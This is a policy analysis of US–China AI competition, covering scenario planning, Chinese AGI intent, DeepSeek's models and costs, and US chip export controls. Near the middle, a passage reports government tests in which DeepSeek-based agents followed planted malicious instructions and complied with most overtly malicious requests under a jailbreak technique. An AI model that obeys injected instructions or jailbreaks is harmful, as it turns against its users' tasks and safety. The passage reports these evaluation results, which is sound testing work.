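Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off, whether catching up with a breakthrough is easy or hard, and whether China is racing to the frontier, meaning the most capable AI anyone has built.

Sullivan and Feldman use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far outpaces humans and can repeatedly improve itself. The alternative is "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which excels at some tasks, such as coding, but struggles with others, such as judgment, and eventually stops improving for a while. Even a narrow lead could be decisive if superintelligence is coming. Otherwise, spending money on spreading existing systems may do more good than spending it on huge research projects.

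A rival can catch up easily if it can steal a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves) or use distillation, which trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Catching up is hard if the best AI depends on hardware, data, talent and institutional experience that nobody can copy as a file. If China were not racing, it would still build large models occasionally, but it would put most of its effort into adopting AI and wait to imitate American advances.

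| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Proposed US policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a national crash program, tighten export controls to the limit, guard models against theft, and discuss loss of control with China |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead without a crash program, pace development for safety, and give allies selective access |
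| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier while building up cyber, biological and military defences, and work with China to keep the technology from rogue states and nonstate groups |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block others, invest in robotics, and spread American systems abroad |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry steadily, push adoption at home and abroad, and keep export controls that do not hinder deployment abroad |
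| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Focus on safety and broad prosperity, and give partners access while keeping critical elements at home |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American AI a pillar of foreign policy, finance data centres abroad, and consider releasing safe systems openly |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure for global industry |

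The right policy on export controls depends on the world. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would restrict every layer of the chip supply chain. In World Seven, they expect controls to help less and, in extreme cases, to hurt the effort to spread American systems. In World Three, the value of controls depends on why catching up is easy. If China has built its own chips and the software to run them, chip controls are essentially useless, but if Chinese developers rely on theft or distillation, controls still give the US more time. Officials deciding whether to keep the controls therefore need to know how China caught up as well as whether it did.

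Some priorities hold across most of the worlds, although their relative importance changes. Sullivan and Feldman start with computing power, including the data centres and energy it requires, then add robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, talent, risk management, the spread of American systems abroad, and cooperation with allies. This list is too broad to settle many arguments. A government with a limited budget would still face choices, such as whether to subsidize another large training run or lend money for data centres overseas, and the better choice depends on which world it is in.

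To make that choice, officials would pick the world they consider most likely as a base case and ask whether each policy makes sense there. They would also prepare for the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. They would then identify which policies work in several worlds, which are reversible, and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong. Openly releasing a powerful model might suit World Seven, for example, but nobody could recall the copies if World One emerged instead.

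Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready for each world, and intelligence agencies to track signs of movement between worlds. They suggest watching the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly others replicate new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment. These are signposts, one for each question, but Sullivan and Feldman don't attach a trigger to any of them. They say officials should recommend changes when a different world begins to look most likely, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough.

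The article also doesn't estimate the observation lag or the decision lag, both of which matter in World Four. American restraint in that world might prevent superintelligence from spreading everywhere, but China could be racing in secret. Restraint would be safe only if American agencies could detect a secret Chinese effort and the government could respond before China pulled ahead.

### Putting numbers on the worlds

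Sullivan and Feldman recommend thinking in probabilities but don't supply any. An official might, for example, estimate a 40% chance of superintelligence, a 60% chance that catching up is hard, and a 30% chance that China is racing. If the three are independent, the probability of each world is the product of its three probabilities. World One's is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 7.2%.

The answers are unlikely to be independent, however, because China's decision to race depends partly on how its leaders judge the pace of progress. Suppose the official thinks there is a 60% chance that China races if superintelligence is achievable, but only a 10% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of racing is still 30%, since 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. The official has not changed any of the three original answers, but the weights of the worlds are now very different:

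| World | If the answers are independent | If racing depends on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| Two | 16.8% | 9.6% |
| Three | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| Four | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| Five | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Six | 25.2% | 32.4% |
| Seven | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| Eight | 16.8% | 21.6% |

Worlds One and Three, in which both countries race toward superintelligence, are now twice as likely as before. World Six is still the most likely and the most comfortable for the United States. An official who planned only for World Six would see little reason for urgency, despite a 24% chance of a superintelligence race.

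The second and third questions are also linked. China can wait if it expects to copy American breakthroughs later, but if its leaders decide that catching up is hard, they have to race now or accept falling behind. This makes Worlds Two and Six less stable than they look in the table, because in both China holds back even though catching up is hard. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge this problem in World Two, where they expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

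American policy can also change the probabilities. Sullivan and Feldman note that tighter export controls can make it harder for China to catch up. If new controls raised the chance of hard catch-up from 60% to 80% in the example, the weight of World One would rise from 14.4% to 19.2%. If the controls also convinced China's leaders that waiting was too risky, raising the chance that China would race in a world with superintelligence from 60% to 80%, World One's weight would reach 25.6%. The controls might improve America's chances of winning an arms race while making that race more likely. Officials therefore need a separate set of weights for each policy they are considering.

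### Is China racing?

The question about China is the only one of the three that concerns a government's intentions, and specialists who read the same Chinese documents answer it differently. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. In Chan's view, they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, research and public services. China's AI companies have concentrated on making models cheaper to run, and many release them openly to win users. The government is also promoting robotics, a major priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund.

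Spending also suggests that China is not racing, at least on the American scale. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But low spending could reflect a lack of means rather than a lack of interest. Chan attributes China's approach partly to shortages of chips and capital, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. If scarcity is the main reason China is not racing, a larger supply of chips could change its behaviour even if its leaders' goals stayed the same.

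Johnson (2025), a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI and broad AI adoption together. He traces this effort through state programs. The 2017 national AI plan listed general AI as a research topic. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city published measures calling for exploration of new paths to AGI. Shanghai started its own AGI program in April 2025. That August, China's cabinet issued its "AI+" plan, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

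These programs are good evidence that Chinese officials take AGI seriously, but weaker evidence that China is racing to build it. Several are local, and Johnson gives few figures for their budgets. Two are competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui for applications of general AI, which would also fit a policy of promoting AI adoption. The AI+ plan calls for AI agents and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Johnson reads this as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, while Chan cites the same initiative as evidence that China wants to integrate AI into ordinary industries.

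Heavy Chinese investment in robots could reflect either a pursuit of AGI or a different priority. Chan treats it as a different priority, but an article in American Affairs describes a Chinese school of thought that considers robots and self-driving cars the best path to AGI. Supporters of this school doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and expect AI to improve by interacting with the physical world. According to the same article, however, the most influential view in Chinese policy is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which supports Chan. An American analyst who watched only the size of China's training runs could miss an attempt to reach AGI through robotics.

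US intelligence agencies have not publicly settled whether China is racing. In its March 2026 threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) wrote that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 and is driving adoption at scale. The assessment's section on AI does not mention AGI. The 2025 edition described a national strategy to become the most influential AI power, also by 2030, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). China could pursue leadership by building the most capable model or by supplying the systems most of the world uses, so this goal does not show whether it is racing.

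China's apparent calm is also evidence. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) recounts that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a think-tank event why the American lead in AI had not been more destabilizing. If Xi Jinping believed American AI companies' claims about their technology, Krejsa suggested, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. One explanation is that China's leaders do not expect AGI to be decisive, or do not expect it soon. They might also be alarmed but lack good options, or be keeping their response secret. China's calm is therefore strongest as evidence against an open, all-out race.

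Better monitoring could narrow these possibilities. Some years ago, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied Chinese research papers and programs and saw a push toward AGI. Its report, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, warned that the United States and its allies lacked the means to gather detailed enough information, and described the study as a one-time demonstration seeking a permanent sponsor. A permanent effort could look for signs that are hard to explain by adoption alone, such as top researchers ceasing to publish or the state directing scarce chips to one laboratory's training runs. Either sign could have an innocent explanation, so analysts would need to see several together.

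The evidence best fits a central government that puts adoption first, while some companies want AGI and local governments fund research toward it. For American planners, how quickly China could start racing may matter more than whether it already is. That speed depends on chips, electricity and talent, which are easier to observe than its leaders' views.

### A rivalry in which AGI exists

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a middle position on Chinese intent. His *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026) concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

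Stokes then assumes, for the sake of argument, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would change the balance between the United States and China. It could do so through economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, or the political effects of all these changes. Stokes also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. This challenges World One, where being first matters so much because superintelligence is supposed to turn quickly into lasting power.

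Sullivan and Feldman's worlds are alternatives, but Stokes divides the future into four successive phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. Phases can serve as triggers, since a government could prepare different actions for each. But Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise had the same difficulty when a company announced that it had crossed a threshold amounting to AGI.

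CNAS therefore recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. It also wants officials to rehearse when and how they would try to block a Chinese AGI program, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. In early September, Stokes said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include military strikes on Chinese data centres. A strike could start a war between nuclear powers, and the decision to launch one would rest on evidence about how close China was to AGI, which American analysts would find very hard to judge.

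### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, contains two scenarios whose decisive difference is American policy. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. In the first scenario, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. US systems are then 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match American laboratories' 2028 releases until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the rules. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China gains military and economic advantages by adopting them faster.

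Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers that offer cheaper models. It asks the US government to restrict those developers' access to chips, deter them from distilling American models, and promote American AI abroad. It also has direct knowledge of distillation, because Chinese laboratories have allegedly distilled its models. Its commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

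Anthropic starts from the premise that computing power is the most important input to AI. More of it lets researchers run more experiments, which produce better methods, and AI increasingly helps develop its successors. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It attributes the narrow gap between Chinese and American models to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation. Anthropic argues that the American lead would grow if Washington closed these routes.

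Chan agrees in testimony that controls have slowed Chinese developers and that distillation is a serious problem. But Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so much and does not fully explain China's progress, since Chinese researchers have published genuine innovations. If Chan is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic puts the current lead at "at least several months" and does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months.

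Chan and Anthropic also disagree about whether controls make themselves less effective over time. Chan says American restrictions pushed China to speed up its effort to make its own chips, and that Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90%. Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, and sees little evidence that it will challenge the American lead. Both accounts can be true, because China's chipmakers could take over a domestic market from which American rules had partly excluded Nvidia and still produce very little by world standards. Total output of advanced chips would therefore be a better signpost than market share. Chan reports that Chinese foundries hope to increase it fivefold within one to two years. If they succeed, Anthropic's assumption will be harder to defend. Continued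 low output would count against the claim that controls are rapidly creating a rival supply chain.

Anthropic also argues that a long lead would make AI safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. That is plausible, but a lead helps only if developers use the extra time for safety, and Anthropic does not say at what lead American companies should slow down. It also expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing. In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, a growing American lead instead drives China to radical action. The danger is milder in Sullivan and Feldman's World Two, where American success leads China to start racing. Anthropic's scenarios include neither reaction and leave out the worlds in which AI progress levels off, so their case for a longer lead assumes that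 AI keeps advancing and China accepts falling behind.

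## The DeepSeek releases as a test of US assumptions

Anthropic's forecast of a long American lead depends on the belief that computing power decides who stays ahead. That belief faced a public test in the winter of 2024–25, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded by Liang Wenfeng, released two models that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek also published its methods and reported needing only about 2,000 chips, of a type Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Some observers concluded that US chip controls had failed, while others concluded that Washington should tighten them.

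### What the controls assumed

The US government never published a list of the assumptions behind its chip controls, but its choices imply at least four:

- American developers were a year or more ahead of Chinese ones.
- Computing power, more than talent or data, limited what Chinese developers could build.
- US rules substantially reduced the computing power they could get.
- Other developers could not easily copy the methods behind frontier models.

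If computing power did not limit Chinese developers, or if export controls did not reduce their access to it, the controls would cost American companies sales and achieve nothing. If the US lead were shorter or methods were easy to copy, the controls would still help, but the time they gained would be less valuable.

### V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, on December 26, 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, to process each token (a word or part of a word). This design, known as a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into small sub-networks and sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore store a great deal of knowledge while using fairly little computation per token.

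*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the idea behind V3's architecture to a Google translation system from 2020 and to several models from 2024. DeepSeek's engineers made it more efficient by storing many numbers in eight bits and by scheduling the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data. The scheduling mattered because they used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until the United States banned those sales in October 2023.

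The famous cost figure comes from multiplying chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending how much text the model can handle at once | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total covers only the official training of V3. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data, and the figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* two days after the market fall of January 27, 2025. The essay cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. That implies roughly $20,000 a chip, or about $41 million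 for the 2,048 chips that trained V3.

DeepSeek's $6 million was the cost of one training run, but people often compared it with the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than DeepSeek's V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train nine to 12 months before his essay. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so matching Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less. Allowing another factor of two because V3 was weaker, he concludes that training it for an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been ordinary progress. This conclusion depends on the fourfold rate, which Amodei calls a guess. If costs only halved each year, ordinary progress would have cut the cost to about a quarter of Sonnet's. Since Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's exact cost, outsiders cannot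 tell whether V3 was cheaper than the trend would predict.

### R1 and answers a computer can check

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and claimed that it performed on par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025), which had been previewed in September 2024. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever earns a reward.

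They started from the base version of V3 and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, and computer code had to pass a set of tests. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared the reward *r* of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

*advantage* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

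If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring a second reward for using the required format. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the right answers and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. The model learns nothing from a question it always or never answers correctly.

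DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without showing it examples of good reasoning. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work. But the answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1, but trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions, 71.5% to 75.7%.

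In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It put R1's training cost at $294,000, which CTV News described as the company's first estimate of that cost. The estimate is again the number of chip hours multiplied by $2, and it covers only the training that turned V3's base model into R1. By this method, the two models together cost about $5.9 million, which still excludes the research behind them. Guo and colleagues also mention preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which they ran on other chips.

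The method spread quickly because it needed few human-written examples and little money. Amodei notes that companies had only begun to spend on this kind of training, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's weights and described how it trained the model. It used about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning problems with worked solutions, to train six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told the magazine that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

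### A market shock a month late

DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store a week after R1's release, NBC DFW reported. On January 27, Nvidia's share price fell about 17% as investors feared that cheaper models would threaten the companies that dominated AI.

Nvidia's share price was a poor signpost of DeepSeek's abilities. It fell when the public noticed DeepSeek, a month after the company had published V3 and its cost figure. Amodei argues that V3 was the real innovation and that R1 essentially reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1. Selling Nvidia also made sense only if cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Amodei expected the opposite, because AI companies spend their savings on training better models. An official who took the fall as proof that chips mattered less would have adopted the investors' assumption without testing it.

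### How far behind was DeepSeek?

The releases refuted the assumption that American developers were a year or more ahead, at least for released models on common tests. Amodei judged that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and R1 appeared four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek had not necessarily caught up, since Amodei found Sonnet much better at real-world coding, and American companies may have had stronger unreleased systems.

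The US government published its own tests of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less to use on average.

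CAISI found larger differences in security. In simulations, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

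Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek trailed far behind. The test results support a clear American advantage, but CAISI did not convert them into months, so they could not show whether the US still led by a year. The security findings are a good reason for companies and agencies to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but they are almost no evidence of whether chip controls work. Despite the security weaknesses, downloads of the models had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

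### Had the controls failed?

The case that the controls had failed is that, after more than two years, a Chinese company had come close to the American frontier with a modest number of weakened chips. Its engineers may even have learned to use chips more efficiently because chips were scarce. If so, the controls were costing American chipmakers sales and leading their customers to need fewer chips.

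The main reply is that DeepSeek's H800s were legal under the 2022 rules, and Amodei thinks Nvidia probably shipped them before the October 2023 ban. Lennart Heim of RAND and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also stressed that DeepSeek could buy these chips legally before the rules changed. V3 is therefore evidence that the 2022 rules were too loose, but the US government had already reached that conclusion 14 months before the model came out. It is very weak evidence about the rules that replaced them, because chips bought before a ban keep working for years. The decision lag for export controls therefore includes the time it takes for a rival's existing chips to become inadequate.

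Amodei also argues that DeepSeek had plenty of chips. If the reported figure of 50,000 is right, its stock was within a factor of two or three of what he guessed the major American AI companies had. He thinks DeepSeek was not much more constrained than those companies, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. This reconciles DeepSeek's success with the claim that chips matter, but it also implies that by early 2025 the controls had done little to hold back China's most impressive AI company.

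Amodei answers that export controls were never meant to keep China from getting tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that well-enforced controls could keep China from reaching that number, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. Keeping China from getting millions of chips is a reasonable goal, but Amodei stated it after DeepSeek's success, and critics could just as reasonably have chosen a standard that the controls failed. No official had said in advance how many chips China could obtain before the policy counted as a failure.

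DeepSeek's own statements support the view that it wanted more computing power. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 DeepSeek's researchers said that a later model, V3.2, had narrower general knowledge than the leading American models partly because it was trained with less computation.

The releases thus weakened the assumption about computing power without refuting it. They showed that a developer could get close to the frontier without the largest cluster of chips, but a company with more chips can still apply the same efficient methods on a larger scale. As for the assumption that the controls reduced China's computing power, the 2022 rules failed in DeepSeek's case, and the stricter rules of 2023 had not yet had a fair test.

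### Copying, with or without permission

Of the US assumptions, the DeepSeek releases most weakened the one that frontier methods are hard to copy. DeepSeek reproduced the main advance behind o1 within months, although OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning steps, and then published its method, which made further copying easier. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that the company "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. V3's engineering was probably harder to reproduce, but DeepSeek published much of that too, and neither Washington nor Beijing could make the methods secret again.

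How much DeepSeek learned directly from American models is still disputed. News reports in January 2025 said OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had distilled their models to train R1. DeepSeek told the *Nature* reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3's base model included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly, but say they did not add such material on purpose.

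DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot settle whether it used OpenAI's examples. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another reviewer, could not rule it out, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed the recipe could probably work without them. The replications are good evidence that R1's reasoning did not require distillation, though they do not show that none took place. Anthropic's later allegations about Chinese laboratories concern other models.

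The replications give some support to Chan's doubts about how much stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead. Stricter limits on access to American models would not prevent a developer from using a published recipe.

### What the later models showed

In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2, which it described as a reasoning-first model built for agents (DeepSeek, 2025). It released a preview of V4, its next major model, on April 24, 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens. V3, released 16 months earlier, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, so by this estimate V4 Pro took about three times as much as V3. That is a small increase from a run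 of about $5 million, given that Amodei had predicted training runs costing billions of dollars. A shortage of chips would explain the small increase, but so would a preference for cheap models, and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's engineers were still finding ways to save computation and memory. When handling a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as many calculations as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much memory to keep track of earlier text.

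V4's distance from the frontier depended on who measured it. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as capable as American models that had come out two months earlier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. DeepSeek's own paper put the gap in reasoning at three to six months. CAISI, which had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, put the overall gap at about eight months. Some of its scores suggest why the estimates differ:

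| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
| Hard cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

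V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science, where both models scored close to perfect, leaving little room for a difference. It fell far behind in cybersecurity and on the two tests that CAISI had kept from developers. DeepSeek may have tuned its models to familiar tests, or the models may be weaker at unfamiliar problems and long tasks.

CAISI also combined all its results into a single scale on which every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

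DeepSeek did better on price than in 2025. On five of seven benchmarks, V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price.

Most of the models DeepSeek released after April belonged to its smaller Flash line. DeepSeek's *Change Log* for July 31 reports that V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters at a time, scored far higher than the April preview of V4 Pro on tests of AI agents. V4.1-Flash came out in September, and an update in October completed tasks faster and with shorter outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). The latest entry on DeepSeek's list of releases, dated November 13, is a set of developer tools. A shortage of chips could explain the focus on small models, but so could customer demand for low prices.

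This record counts against both confident readings of early 2025, that chips had stopped mattering and that the US lead would widen. If chips had stopped mattering, DeepSeek should have closed most of the gap by 2026, but CAISI put the gap at eight months. That is within the seven to ten months Amodei had estimated for V3, though the two used very different methods. The gap did not clearly widen either. Amodei had expected rising costs to quickly end the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models, but fifteen months later V4 was roughly level on agent tasks with Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, from two other Chinese developers. The evidence slightly favours the view that computing power still limited DeepSeek, because the company kept improving and still trailed. It cannot show how much of the remaining lead the controls produced, since nobody can observe how far DeepSeek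 would have got without them.

### One event, opposite policies

Supporters and critics of the controls could both claim DeepSeek's success because it was consistent with both of their theories. Suppose an official in 2024 thought it equally likely that the controls were useless and that they were working slowly. A strong, cheap Chinese model might have had an 80% chance of appearing by early 2025 if the controls were useless, and a 60% chance if they were working slowly, since DeepSeek already had its H800s. Seeing the model should then have raised the official's belief that the controls were useless from 50% to only 57% (0.8 ÷ 1.4), so the release, though dramatic, was weak evidence about whether the controls were working.

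A more informative event would have been the release of a Chinese model that matched the newest American ones on private tests, by a developer that had bought all its chips after October 2023. If that had a 40% chance of happening under useless controls and a 5% chance under working ones, it would have raised the official's belief that the controls were useless to 89%. These probabilities are invented, but writing them down in advance would have forced both sides to say what they expected to see.

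The trigger entry is blank in this case's six-entry record. Washington could have written a trigger for each assumption in 2024. If Chinese models came within 12 months of American ones on tests that their developers had not seen, agencies would stop making plans that needed a year's margin. If a Chinese developer came within six months using chips acquired after the 2023 ban, the Commerce Department would review whether the controls worked. By Amodei's estimate, V3 was close enough to American models to justify having CAISI run the private tests for the first trigger. V3 would not have met the second, because it was more than six months behind and its chips were probably acquired before the ban.

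## US chip export rules from 2022 to 2026

The US government never published triggers for its chip controls, but it revised the controls repeatedly, and each revision shows which assumption officials had stopped acting on. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes US export rules, including which chips need a licence and how strictly to judge applications. From 2022, it reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that exporters could apply but should expect a refusal.

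### October 2022: two tests at once

American officials had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later, on October 7, BIS announced licence requirements for chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

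The rule denied the chips to all of China partly because Washington assumed that controls aimed only at military buyers would fail. As the Center for Strategic and International Studies explains in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, China's policy of military-civil fusion gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology.

Officials also assumed that slow links between chips would make a fast chip much less useful for training large models, because training one takes many chips that constantly exchange results. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* later judged that BIS had put too much weight on link speed and had underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. Manufacturers could also understate a chip's link speed, or sell chips whose links buyers could speed up later.

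In November 2022, one month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, which DeepSeek later used to train V3, followed in March 2023. Both chips kept their full processing speed.

### October 2023: a new score

BIS responded on October 17, 2023, eleven months after the A800 appeared. Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions* describes how the agency dropped link speed as a test. BIS instead judged chips by total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The density measure stops buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using many small, efficient chips instead of one large one.

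The rule also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It was to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 BIS told Nvidia that the restrictions on its best data-centre chips applied immediately.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) noted press reports that further updates would come at least annually. This schedule was the closest BIS came to announcing a trigger. But a yearly review only sets when officials will look at the evidence, and nobody outside the government knew what evidence would lead them to change a threshold.

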